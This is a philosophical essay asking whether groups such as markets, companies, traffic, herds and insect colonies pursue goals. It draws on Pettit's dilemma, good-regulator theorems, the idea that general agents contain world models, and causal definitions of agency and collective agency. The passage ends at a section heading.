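Even a simple machine can make mistakes of this kind. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes a robot whose job is to stand glasses, cups and bottles upright on a table. Its receptors keep scanning the tabletop. If a bottle is lying on its side, the robot rolls to it, grips it and lifts it, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction.

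The robot's goal is a condition, that everything on the table is upright, and the robot acts only when that condition fails. It represents a bottle with an internal state that changes depending on whether the bottle is standing or lying down. In poor light that state can be wrong, and the robot may try to lift a bottle that is already upright. It may also correctly detect a bottle at the table's edge and still knock it to the floor. A marble in a bowl that comes to rest against a ruler has made neither mistake, because it has no internal state that could misrepresent where the bottom of the bowl is.

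Representing something isn't enough to make a system an agent, though. A sunflower has to register where the light is coming from to follow the sun, but Pettit doesn't count it as an agent, because it has to cope with only a slight variation, the sun's changing angle.

### Three kinds of representation

People who say that a goal requires a representation of the outcome can mean quite different things:

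- *Information about the present* is a state that varies with how things are now, like the reading on a thermometer.
- A *stored target* is a record of how things are supposed to be. Okasha describes one way to use it, in which a system compares the record with its actual state and then changes its actual state to match.
- A *prediction*, in the sense that matters here, is an estimate of what each available option would bring, like a chess player's thoughts about where each move would lead.

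A system can respond early to a disturbance without predicting it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a cow. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if ice-cold air streams past the cow, its blood gets warmer without cooling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before the blood cools. A reflex that links cold skin to extra heat would produce this apparent foresight without comparing any options.

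| System | Information about the present | Stored target | Prediction for each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | None that guides it | None | None |
| Thermostat | Sensor reading | The setting | None |
| Market | Prices, unsold stock | None, though traders have their own | Only traders' forecasts for their own deals |
| Ant colony | Scent marks, the pull of a load | None obvious beyond each ant's pull towards the nest | None needed in the maze model |
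| Company | Accounts, sales reports | Plans and budgets | Forecasts for rival plans |

The ball has a position, of course, but gravity acts on the ball itself and not on any record of where it is.

A company's documents count as a stored target only if they guide what it does. A slogan about delighting customers doesn't count if no manager ever consults it. But if the directors cut the planned number of new shops from ten to five, and the property team stops looking for sites after the fifth, then the plan was guiding the company. The company was also retargetable, since a small change to the plan redirected it without affecting its ability to open shops.

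### Do prices represent anything?

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices let people use knowledge scattered among strangers. In his example, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and users everywhere economise on it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a profitable new use for the metal.

In the crate market, the price first settled at 20 dollars, then rose to 23 when disease cut supply by 15 crates at every price. If supply had stayed the same and buyers had wanted 15 more crates at every price, the price would also have risen to 23, because 115 − 2p = 3p at that price. The number of crates sold would have been 69 instead of 54, but a buyer who sees only the price can't tell which change caused the rise, and doesn't need to know when deciding how many crates to buy today.

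A price carries information about scarcity, and people act on it, so it is a representation by a fairly ordinary standard. Hayek was right to think it remarkable. But a state can carry information without anything comparing it with a target. Tree rings, for example, carry information about past rainfall, but nothing compares their width with a target width. The traders in the crate market compare the price with their own values and costs, but nobody compares it with a target price for the market.

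No separate part of the market stores a target of zero excess demand the way a heating controller's setting stores a target temperature. A defender of market goals could still argue that zero is the target, because any gap between supply and demand prompts a correction, just as a fallen bottle does. But the market has no setting that somebody could change to make the crate market settle with sellers producing ten crates more than ordinary buyers want. They would have to change what the traders want or buy the extra ten every round. Governments have bought up surplus farm products in this way to support prices, and in that case the target is in the government's policy.

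### A belief without an aim

A *prediction market* comes closer to having a belief of its own. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a flood this winter trades at 65 cents, people usually read the price as a 65% chance of a flood.

Suppose three people trade. Mia has 200 dollars and thinks a flood is 90% likely. Noor has 100 dollars and thinks it is 60% likely, and Sam has 100 dollars and thinks it is 20% likely. Suppose also that each of them bets so as to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which is a standard way of modelling a cautious gambler. Someone with wealth *w* who puts the chance at *q* then wants

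w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts at price *p*, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales balance only when the price equals the average of the three estimates, weighted by wealth:

(200 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2) / 400 = 0.65.

None of the three thinks the chance is 65%. If the flood comes, Mia ends up with about 277 dollars, Noor with 92 and Sam with 31, so Mia's opinion counts for more in the next market. These changes match Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, although nobody applies it to the group.

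The price therefore behaves a lot like a belief. It responds to evidence, the weights behind it improve with experience, and it can differ from what every trader thinks. Yet the traders as a group aren't trying to cause or prevent a flood. Those who bought contracts would profit from a flood, and those who sold them would lose money. A town council could decide to raise the flood wall whenever the price goes above 50 cents, but then the council would have the target of keeping the streets dry, and the market would only provide information.

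Markets could even supply a prediction for each option. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system in which betting markets estimate which policies would increase national welfare, but elected representatives set the target by defining how welfare is measured.

### Does success require a model?

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims, roughly, that nobody can control a system well without a model of it. If that were true, an observer could infer from success alone that the controller has a representation of the system. In their set-up, a regulator responds to a system's state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure this variation by *entropy*, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more scattered.

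Suppose a heater keeps a room at 20 degrees by running on high in cold weather, on medium in mild weather and not at all in warm weather. If it ran on high on half of the mild days instead, the room would sometimes reach 23. Making the more common temperature even more common always lowers the entropy, so the best regulator never mixes responses that lead to different temperatures in the same weather. Using two responses that lead to the same temperature adds needless complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives exactly one response to each state of the weather, and this is all Conant and Ashby mean by calling it a model.

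The good regulator theorem proves very little about internal models. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) notes that a regulator that just copied its input would qualify as a model, and that the proof assumes perfect information about the system's state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the "model" could be a rule that gives the same response in every state. Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledge that a needlessly complicated regulator can be just as successful without being a model. The theorem also counts uniform outcomes as success, whether or not anybody wants them. The entropy is zero whether a heater keeps the room at exactly 5 degrees or exactly 20, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a stored target.

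Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator but requires an observer. The observer picks a set of good states for the combined system of the regulator and its surroundings. The regulator is good if that set contains a collection of states that the system never leaves once it is there. The observer can then always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates consistently and which imply that its goal will continue to be met.

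By this definition even a doorstop has a single belief, roughly that the door is in a good position and will stay in one, and that belief never changes. A detective who rules out suspects as clues come in also qualifies, but the detective's beliefs depend on the clues. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model is trivial, and that the goal and the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system.

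They also mention that a basin of attraction is a set of states that a system never leaves. So an observer can use an attractor to attribute beliefs of this sort to a system with little extra work, much as they can use it to get a Lyapunov function. An observer who counts any egg price between one and seven dollars as good could credit the farms with believing that the price will stay in that range, as long as it does stay there.

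Wentworth's own repair makes it harder for a regulator to work without a real model. Suppose a night nurse watches a patient and leaves a note for the doctor, without knowing what the doctor will have to decide in the morning. The shortest note that still allows the best possible decision, whatever comes up, must keep everything the nurse saw that bears on the patient's condition and leave out everything else. Wentworth proves that such a note is equivalent to a list of the probabilities of each possible condition, given the night's evidence. The proof requires optimal decisions, information that arrives in stages, a penalty for storing more of it, and later problems varied enough that any difference in those probabilities could matter.

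A price is also a short note, but it leaves out too much to pass this test. Hayek's tin users could ignore why tin was scarce, but other decisions depend on the cause of a shortage. Someone deciding whether to build a crate factory needs to know if the shortage will last, and a price of 23 dollars could result from either a disease that will soon be over or a permanent rise in demand.

### What general agents must know

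Richens and colleagues prove a stronger theorem by asking for success at many goals instead of one. An experimenter can give their agent any goal made up of steps, such as reaching one place and then another. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the chances of moving between them never change;
- the agent always sees which state it is in and doesn't choose at random;
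- for every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can question such an agent can work out how its environment behaves. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and the questioner lets the agent choose between two tasks. It can press a green button and then have the door open *at most* k times in 20 pushes, or press a red button and then have it open *more than* k times. An ideal agent picks the task more likely to succeed, so it presses red when k is 13 or less and green when k is 14 or more. The agent never reports a probability, but the questioner can estimate one from the value of k where it switches to green, since 14 out of 20 is 70%.

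If the true probability is P, the estimate is off by no more than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with goals of up to 101 steps and δ = 0.1, that comes to about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

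*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the second assumption if δ is below one half. An agent can then achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so, because the goal concerns the real state of the world, which the agent may not be able to see.

Little of this applies to groups. Nobody can instruct the egg market to reach six dollars, stay there for a month and then fall to three, so it isn't the kind of system the theorem describes. The crate market, whose price responds only to the present shortage or glut, is closer to what Richens and colleagues call a *myopic* agent, one that optimizes only for the next step. They prove that such an agent needs no model of its environment.

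The theorem does bear on a company that could carry out almost any plan its owners gave it. But the theorem guarantees a model of the world, and the experimenter supplies the goal. Richens and colleagues also say they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. If a company's behaviour does encode a model, the theorem leaves open whether that model is in the files, in one manager's head or spread across the company.

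### Too easy to find, and sometimes missing

It is easy to attribute representations to simple systems. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth remarks that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and using it to make decisions, while the models they build of *E. coli* are simple dynamical systems. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) goes further and proposes Daisyworld as a candidate for having a world model. Daisyworld is an imaginary planet on which dark daisies absorb sunlight and pale ones reflect it. As its sun gets brighter, the pale daisies spread and keep the planet cool. If this is enough for a world model, it is hard to think of a stable group that lacks one.

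A stricter test is to change the supposed representation, leave the world alone, and see whether the system behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues describe how researchers use this test to look for world models inside neural networks. The alleged scheme to inflate Urner Barry's egg quotations amounted to the same test. If the allegations are true, restaurants paid more because a published number had gone up, as they would have if eggs had become scarcer. So the quotation passes as a representation of the present state of the market, but not as a target, because publishing a price of two dollars couldn't by itself bring eggs down to that price permanently.

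Another difficulty is that a group's representation may be outside its members or spread among them. An ant trail stores the way to food on the ground, and a ship's chart can show a position that no single sailor worked out. A honeybee swarm compares sites for a new home even though most scouts inspect only one, because scouts dance longer for better sites and so recruit more bees to them.

It would be arbitrary to require a representation to be inside somebody's head. But someone who thinks the egg market has a target spread among thousands of farms and shops should be able to say which of their states make up that target, and how changing those states would change it. This is easy to do for the bees. If an experimenter makes a poor site look better to the scouts who visit it, more of the swarm should favour it.

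The hardest cases for the criterion are animals that seem to pursue an end without representing it. *Portia*, a hunting spider, will take a detour that puts its prey out of sight, and it appears to study the terrain first. Okasha reports that experiments found no planning in this behaviour, although it looks like a planned use of Elster's indirect strategy. At each moment the spider picks its direction by a rule of thumb about the horizontal lines in its view, and the rule happens to take it to the prey. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour in general could work like this, because the world is its own best model.

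Even the tidying robot might have no stored target. A designer could wire it so that detecting a fallen bottle directly triggers lifting, with no separate record of how bottles should be. Anyone who still says that this robot or the spider has a goal can't require a stored target, and so can't rule out a market merely because it lacks one.

Finding a stored target is much better evidence than failing to find one, since a ball in a bowl has no stored target. But the target may not belong to the group. The plan for ten new shops could exist only in the owner's notebook, while the staff who find the sites and sign the leases are working for their wages and have never heard of it.

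## Whether members' own aims already explain the pattern

The owner wanted ten shops and the staff wanted their wages. Those two facts seem to account for every lease the company signed, and it isn't obvious what anyone would add by saying that the company itself was pursuing ten shops. In 2014 Pettit turned this kind of doubt into a dilemma for people who attribute goals to groups because of how the groups behave. It runs roughly as follows:

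1. A group produces a pattern that looks as if the group were aiming at it.
2. Either the aims that members have independently of the group explain the pattern, or they don't.
3. If they do, the pattern would have arisen anyway, and adding a group agent explains nothing more.
4. If they don't, there must be some other reason why people with aims of their own keep the pattern going.
5. Pettit's candidate for that reason is a commitment to what somebody says in the group's name.

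He concludes that only groups that can speak for themselves are agents we could recognise as agents.

He gives a market's clearing price, the price at which supply matches demand, as one example of a pattern that members' aims explain. In the crate market, buyers wanted cheap crates and sellers wanted income, and the bids they made for those reasons were enough to bring the price to 20 dollars. Assuming that the market was also *trying* to clear would not change the predicted prices.

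Another example is rush-hour traffic that blocks an ambulance. Each driver is only trying to get home, though from a helicopter the cars might seem to be closing every gap just before the ambulance gets there. Nobody is seriously tempted to say that the traffic wants to keep the patient from the hospital. People are more tempted to say this kind of thing about markets, perhaps because the outcome is welcome. Protesters who had agreed to block the road could look exactly the same from the helicopter.

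In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) uses a similar test to argue that some groups really are agents. If social scientists can't explain what a group does without treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to believe it is one, much as physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because their explanations require them. List thinks firms and states pass this test, while pedestrians on a street and workers on strike don't, even though the strikers are cooperating. The result depends a lot on what exactly is indispensable, though. A transport planner may need Beckmann's function to predict traffic without needing the idea that the traffic seeks to minimise it.

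Pettit describes an in-between case, in which people on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child. They are pursuing the rescue together, but each of them wants the child saved, and that shared wish explains the chain. Pettit asks what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We can't answer that from how the group is organised, so we would have to guess what helpful individuals would come up with.

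### When a group decides what most of its members reject

In some organised groups, members' own views don't settle what the group does. Suppose three directors run an egg cooperative and agree that it should build a new barn if and only if demand will grow and the loan is affordable.

| | Will demand grow? | Is the loan affordable? | Build the barn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | No | No |
| Omar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
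| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each director's own views are consistent. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. It can arise under majority voting and almost any other procedure that sets the group's view on each issue from the members' views on that issue. He suggests that the group check each new vote against the earlier ones and, if they conflict, discuss which to give up. The directors might decide to keep their first two votes and build.

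The cooperative then builds a barn that two of its three directors voted against. Ruth signs the loan agreement because the cooperative has decided to build and she goes along with its decisions, not because of her own opinion of the barn.

A sceptic could reply that Ruth's own aims do explain her signature, since she may just want to keep her seat on the board. Pettit can accept that. On his account, members have to go along with the group knowingly but not gladly, so somebody who takes a job to avoid starvation can still be a member. Ruth's wish to keep her seat explains why she follows the cooperative's decisions. It doesn't explain why she signs for a barn, because if the minutes had recorded a decision not to build, the same wish would have led her not to sign. The traders in the crate market have no comparable record of a collective decision about price to follow.

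This is also why speech matters so much to Pettit. A commentator who says that the market wants lower interest rates is making a report, which may be wrong, and no trader has to act on it. When the chair announces that the cooperative will build, the announcement itself makes building the cooperative's intention, provided the directors go along with it. The cooperative therefore can't tell the bank later that it was mistaken about what it intended.

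The owner who keeps a plan for ten shops in a notebook is harder to classify. Pettit considers groups that follow a single spokesperson, an arrangement he takes from Thomas Hobbes, and concedes that such a group may really be one powerful person who gets others to carry out his or her wishes. That seems the right description of the company if the owner never shares the plan.

### Traders whose minds hardly matter

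The dilemma suggests an experiment in which we change what the members want. A pattern that came from their separate aims should then change too, while one that the group is pursuing should persist. A company that still opens its ten shops after replacing all its staff would pass this test for a collective goal.

In a double auction, Gode and Sunder's programs, which bid at random but never at a loss, achieved nearly all the available gains from trade, about as much as business students did. It is hard to think of a more drastic change to the traders' minds than replacing students with these programs, yet the market stayed efficient. If holding firm under such a change were a sign of a collective goal, we would have to say that the auction has efficiency as a goal.

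Pettit's defenders can reply that the trading rules produce the pattern. The rules stayed the same when programs replaced students, and they favour the buyers who value the good most, whether or not anybody has thought about it. This reply is sound, but it changes the argument, because members' aims now explain the pattern only together with the rules they act under. Companies have rules too, so someone could say that wages, contracts and a budget explain the ten shops, and that the company has no goal either.

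The argument can still hold, but only if we look at the content of the rules. The auction's rules cover who may bid and when, not efficiency. A company's rules require the staff to carry out the current plan, which is why changing the plan redirects the company. Both outcomes persist when motives change, and an observer has to find out what sustains them.

Fragility also doesn't show that a group lacks a goal. The people on the beach would let go of one another's hands if they stopped caring about the child.

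### Explaining a practice by its benefits

When members' aims don't seem to explain a pattern, people may claim that the group keeps it up because the group benefits. Classic social science contains many such claims. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, lists several, including the claims that societies have religious rituals because rituals promote solidarity, and that they have unequal ranks because inequality gets people to fill indispensable but unattractive posts.

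These are *functional explanations*, which explain a practice by its effects. They need more than evidence that the practice has a good effect. In *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004), a set of seminar notes by several students, Elizabeth Holzer mentions a study finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school. Her instructor comments that this is only a claim about breakfast's effects. Explaining why children eat breakfast by its effect on their marks would require a feedback mechanism, some way for good marks to lead to more breakfasts.

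Jon Elster made this demand of Marxist theories in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982). Biologists can usually meet it, because natural selection provides the route. Elster thought social scientists mostly can't, but he allowed an exception for competing firms. Suppose some egg farms happen to keep a spare henhouse empty and survive flu outbreaks more often than other farms. After several outbreaks, most of the remaining farms have a spare henhouse, even if no farmer kept one for that reason. Here the benefit does explain the practice, but the industry needn't have had any goal.

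It is too easy to explain an outcome by pointing to someone who benefits, unless the explanation must also give a mechanism. Elster complained that Marxists could explain any government policy by the profits of individual capitalists, by the interest of the whole class in restraining them, or by the need to make capitalism look legitimate. Someone could likewise say that the market is serving shoppers when egg prices fall, and that when prices rise it is keeping farms in business so that shoppers will have eggs next year.

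The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanation in Marxism, replied that we can know why something exists without knowing how it came about. Another of the students, Eva Williams, quotes a passage in which he argues that someone can correctly say giraffes have long necks because long necks help them feed, without saying how that usefulness produced or preserved the neck. Evidence for such a claim could come from comparing similar cases.

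Cohen has a point. If villages kept a peacemaking ceremony where it reduced feuds and dropped it where it didn't, that would be fair evidence that the benefit mattered. But it wouldn't show whose goal peace was. The feedback might run through a village council that wants peace, through families who each want their own sons alive, or through feuding villages dying out. Only the council would make a good case that the village was pursuing peace as a group, so "why without how" is not enough to establish a collective goal. Schwartz (1993), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms is a better defence even of functional explanation than Cohen's reliance on laws.

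Pettit offers a different partial defence, that a benefit may explain why a practice is *resilient* even if it doesn't explain why the practice began or what keeps it going from year to year. The villagers might hold their ceremony out of habit, but revive it if it lapsed and the feuds returned. The ceremony would then persist in the way a marble in a bowl does, by returning after a disturbance, and we would still have to ask who revived it.

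### A herd of fleet deer

A pattern can also benefit a group even though that benefit played no part in producing it. The biologist George Williams gave the classic example in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). A fast herd of deer is safer from predators than a slow one. But the deer are fast because predators caught the slow ones before they could breed, and the herd is fast only because its members are. Its speed is a *fortuitous group benefit*, a by-product of what helps each animal. Williams thought that a division of labour, with the deer that see best standing guard for the rest, would be better evidence of adaptation by the herd.

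Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, work out when biologists are justified in treating a group as an agent that tries to maximise its own reproduction. A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose that a deer has one surviving offspring on average, plus 0.1 for every guard in its group, and that standing guard costs the guard 0.5. Two groups of ten contain different numbers of guards:

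| Group | Offspring per guard | Offspring per other deer | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 guards, 2 others | 1.3 | 1.8 | 14 |
| 2 guards, 8 others | 0.7 | 1.2 | 11 |

The group with more guards does better. But if offspring take after their parents, guards fall from 50% of the population to 47.2%, because the other deer within each group leave more offspring. An equation by the geneticist George Price separates the two effects. Competition between the groups adds 3.6 percentage points to the guards' share, and competition within them removes 6.4. Anyone who assumed the groups were maximising their offspring would have expected guarding to spread.

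Now suppose that each group consists of clones, with ten guards in one and none in the other. The totals are 15 and 10, so the guards' share rises to 60%. No competition within the groups works against guarding, so the assumption gives the right prediction.

Gardner and Grafen prove six links between this way of thinking about groups and the way gene frequencies change. All six hold if the group's members are clones. Four hold if members differ genetically but something, such as policing, gives them all the same expected reproduction. In that case, a better design for the group might exist, but the genetic variants it needs might never end up in the same group. None holds if members differ genetically and are free to compete.

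Gardner and Grafen call a trait a *group adaptation* only if selection shaped it for the group's reproduction. A trait that happens to help the group doesn't count, however much it helps. Worker honeybees police one another by suppressing each other's reproduction, and the colony benefits, but this policing doesn't count either. It has to be in place before selection can shape traits for the colony's sake, so Gardner and Grafen explain it by the workers' own genetic interests.

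Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extend the proof to insect colonies with a single breeding queen and sterile workers. All six links hold even if the workers' genes control what the colony does, although selection can act on those genes only if the queen is related to the workers. All six fail if workers can breed or there are several queens, as in most real insect societies. Gardner and Grafen take a more practical view and would still treat a colony as a unit when competition inside it is negligible.

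The quantity such a colony maximises is still an as-if objective, since the proof doesn't require any ant to represent it. But it helps explain why colonies have their present traits, since earlier colonies with those traits reproduced more, whereas Beckmann's function doesn't explain why any driver takes a particular route.

### Must a group be able to speak?

Ant colonies don't issue statements, so Pettit's 2014 conclusion seems to exclude them. Yet in 2023 Pettit wrote that ant colonies and beehives act for discernible goals much as a single animal does. The two positions are compatible if the speech requirement applies only to people. The dilemma concerns why members with aims of their own sustain a pattern that those aims don't explain. Ruth could refuse to sign, so we need to know why she doesn't. Pettit thinks an ant has no such discretion. Inherited dispositions can sustain the colony's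 pattern, as commitment does in the cooperative.

Pettit also seems willing to count a flock of birds that finds food because each bird heads for any food it detects and stays close to its neighbours. This case is harder to reconcile with his dilemma. Each bird's own dispositions already explain where the flock goes, and those dispositions may well have evolved because they help the individual bird, which would make the flock more like a herd of fleet deer.

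On List's account, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. Speech isn't one of these conditions. Being easy to interpret as an agent is evidence of meeting them, but isn't the same as meeting them. It is more plausible to treat speech the same way, as unusually good evidence of a group's goal, than as a requirement for having one. A ring of producers secretly rigging egg quotations, for example, would have good reason not to announce its aims, and outsiders might not recognise it as a group at all, but it would still have a goal.

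Groups of AI agents could also meet List's conditions. He describes a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics. He also notes that researchers working on systems of many AI agents tend to study how the agents interact, and less often ask whether the whole system has become an agent.

Such groups could easily meet a speech requirement, because a language model can produce a sentence like "our team aims to cut delivery times" whether or not it affects what the other programs do. Changing the sentence while leaving each program's own instructions alone would provide better evidence. If the programs then worked towards the new aim, the statement would be playing the same role as the minutes did for Ruth. A developer could also build programs that follow a shared target automatically, with no more discretion than Pettit allows an ant, and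 that group could have a goal without stating it.

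## Whether behaviour follows when the consequences change

An observer can change what a group's actions lead to, rather than what the group says it wants. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm sets its price to make a profit, so it would probably charge a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

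Their main example is a mouse standing in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to 75% of the time and slides the other way otherwise. Heading right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and heading left with probability 30%. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, a mouse that has had time to learn this heads left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it does best by heading away from the square where the cheese usually is.

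Kenton and colleagues check whether a system's reaction to a change disappears once its choices make no difference to anything, because not every reaction is evidence of a goal. A pond freezes in cold weather, but it would freeze even if freezing had no further effects. In the model of the crate market, the price also fails this check. It rises whenever there is a shortage, and if traders stopped reacting to prices, it would keep rising forever, even though the rise no longer did anything to end the shortage.

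A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition either. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most AI systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts to new consequences and the finished system usually doesn't. Whether a group counts as an agent can therefore depend on how much of its history we include. Ants that follow fixed rules might not adapt in an afternoon, but their species might over many generations.

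### Redirecting a robot, a ball and a market

Flint's idea of retargetability involves changing the system instead of its surroundings. Altering a few cells in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest, but somebody would have to reshape the valley to make the ball roll somewhere else by itself.

This separates the robot from the ball, but it is harder to apply to a market. If a government charges sellers five dollars for every crate, they offer 3 × (p − 5) crates, and the price settles at 23 dollars instead of 20. Changing one number in a tax law has redirected the whole market, and the price now returns to 23 after a disturbance as reliably as it used to return to 20. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up, so it isn't clear how we could find out which part is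 the agent by redirecting the system.

The tax is a small change on paper, but it moves the price only by raising every seller's costs, which is more like reshaping the valley than editing the robot's memory. By contrast, the company that halved its plan for new shops redirected its property team without changing anybody's wages.

### A fine for the city and a toll for the drivers

Pigou's two roads allow a clearer comparison. Everyone uses the short road, which takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and nobody uses the highway, which always takes an hour. Suppose there are 10,000 drivers, and the national government starts fining their city one dollar per driver for every minute the average trip exceeds 45 minutes, the lowest possible average. The city owes 150,000 dollars a day. If it pays out of its reserves, the fine doesn't change any driver's travel time or expenses, so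 they all stay on the short road.

Dividing the fine equally among the drivers hardly changes which road they take. Each now pays 15 dollars a day, but a driver who moves to the highway shortens the average trip by only 0.006 minutes and so saves 0.6 cents. If drivers value a minute at 20 cents, about five of the 10,000 will switch. After that, any driver who switched would lose time worth more than the 0.6 cents. The drivers still don't split evenly, though doing so would spare them the whole fine and save them an average of a quarter of an hour each.

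Now suppose that the city charges a toll on the short road instead, worth x hours of a driver's time when a share x uses it. The short road then costs x + x = 2x hours in total and the highway still costs one hour. The two are equal when x is one half, so half the drivers move and the average trip falls to 45 minutes. (The drivers gain only if the city gives the money back, since those on the short road spend 30 minutes driving and pay a toll worth another 30.)

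Almost no drivers reacted to the fine, which changed what their behaviour cost them as a group, but half reacted to the toll, which changed what each driver's own choice cost that driver. Each driver is therefore an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but the group is not an agent pursuing short trips.

The toll also makes the drivers look much more public-spirited than they are. If we count the toll as time, Beckmann's function for the short road becomes x², which is exactly the total time that drivers spend on it. The traffic therefore now minimises total travel time, and continues to do so if the roads change. If engineers cut the highway trip to 40 minutes, drivers move until 2x = 2/3, which puts a third of them on the short road, the best possible split. An observer who changed only the speed of the highway would see the drivers reach the best split every time.

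But that success comes from the toll's formula. If the toll were fixed at 30 minutes, the faster highway would leave only a sixth of the drivers on the short road, which is too few. An observer therefore learns most by changing consequences that matter a lot to the group but hardly affect what any member gains by acting differently alone.

### When one decision-maker can stand in for many

Kenton and colleagues' method has trouble with groups. If a person and a robot are working towards the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which the researchers regard as a mistake. Another of their examples has the opposite problem. Some learning programs consist of a *critic*, whose objective is to predict accurately the reward each action will bring, and an *actor*, whose objective is to take the action the critic rates highest. Neither part has reward as its objective, but the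 program as a whole seems to seek it.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers an account of when it is right to describe several agents as one. It compares two causal models of the same system. The low-level model includes every member and how each would respond to changes, while the high-level model replaces some or all of them with a single decision-maker. A mapping between the models translates both what happens and what an experimenter might change.

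The high-level model is a faithful summary if two ways of making a prediction always agree:

1. Change something in the low-level model, see what happens, and translate the result.
2. Translate the change first, and then see what the high-level model predicts.

Suppose action A earns a reward 30% of the time and action B 60%. The critic rates them 0.3 and 0.6, and the actor takes B. If the experimenter raises A's chance to 80%, the critic's rating rises to 0.8 and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted the reward would also switch. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that such an agent is a faithful summary of the actor and critic for a program that makes one decision.

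They call something an agent relative to a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a score. In every situation, the agent must act as a rational pursuer of that score would, usually by taking the action with the highest expected score given how everyone else is behaving. If every outcome scores 7, every action is equally good, so even the rock in the pipe counts as a perfectly rational agent. This description never makes a false prediction because it doesn't rule out any behaviour.

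To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues define a *non-trivial* agent as one that, given the same observations, acts differently in at least two situations. The rock fails this test, and so does the thermostat, which turns on the heat in a cold room whether or not the heater has been rewired. But the definition doesn't require the score to explain the difference in behaviour, so it still allows a constant score. For example, the price in the crate market changes when the supply curve shifts. If a model treats the curve as part of the situation, the price meets the definition of a non-trivial agent, with a goal under which every outcome is equally good.

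Sharing a goal isn't always enough to make people a collective agent. In one of the paper's examples, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, both get 1 if they both choose 0, and neither gets anything if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by changing alone, so the players have two stable outcomes. A single decision-maker controlling both choices would always pick 1 for each, so summarising the players as one decision-maker isn't faithful. The summary becomes faithful if each player chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Whether two people with the same goal act as one can therefore depend on how they reason about each other.

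### Ruling a collective agent out

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. If the members' rules for acting stay the same whatever happens elsewhere, no faithful summary can represent the group as a decision-maker whose rule changes. This is because each member still responds to the same observations in the same way when something outside the group changes. The members' combined behaviour, given what they observe, therefore stays the same too, and a faithful summary has to reflect that.

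Gode and Sunder's random traders seem to meet one of the theorem's conditions, because they followed the same bidding rule in every market. If the summary meets the other conditions, the market's efficiency doesn't make the traders a non-trivial collective agent.

One condition is that every change in the high-level model must correspond to some change in the low-level one. Another is that the summary must not combine different things that the members might observe. Suppose two rooms each have a heater that comes on below 20 degrees. If both rooms are at 20, neither heater runs. If one room is at 15 and the other at 25, one heater runs. The average temperature is 20 in both cases, so a summary that records only the average makes the building appear to have changed its policy, even though neither heater's rule has changed.

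The theorem doesn't apply to commuters, who take a different route when the roads or the other drivers change. It can rule out a collective goal in a group of simple machines, but it can't settle whether most groups of people have one.

### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

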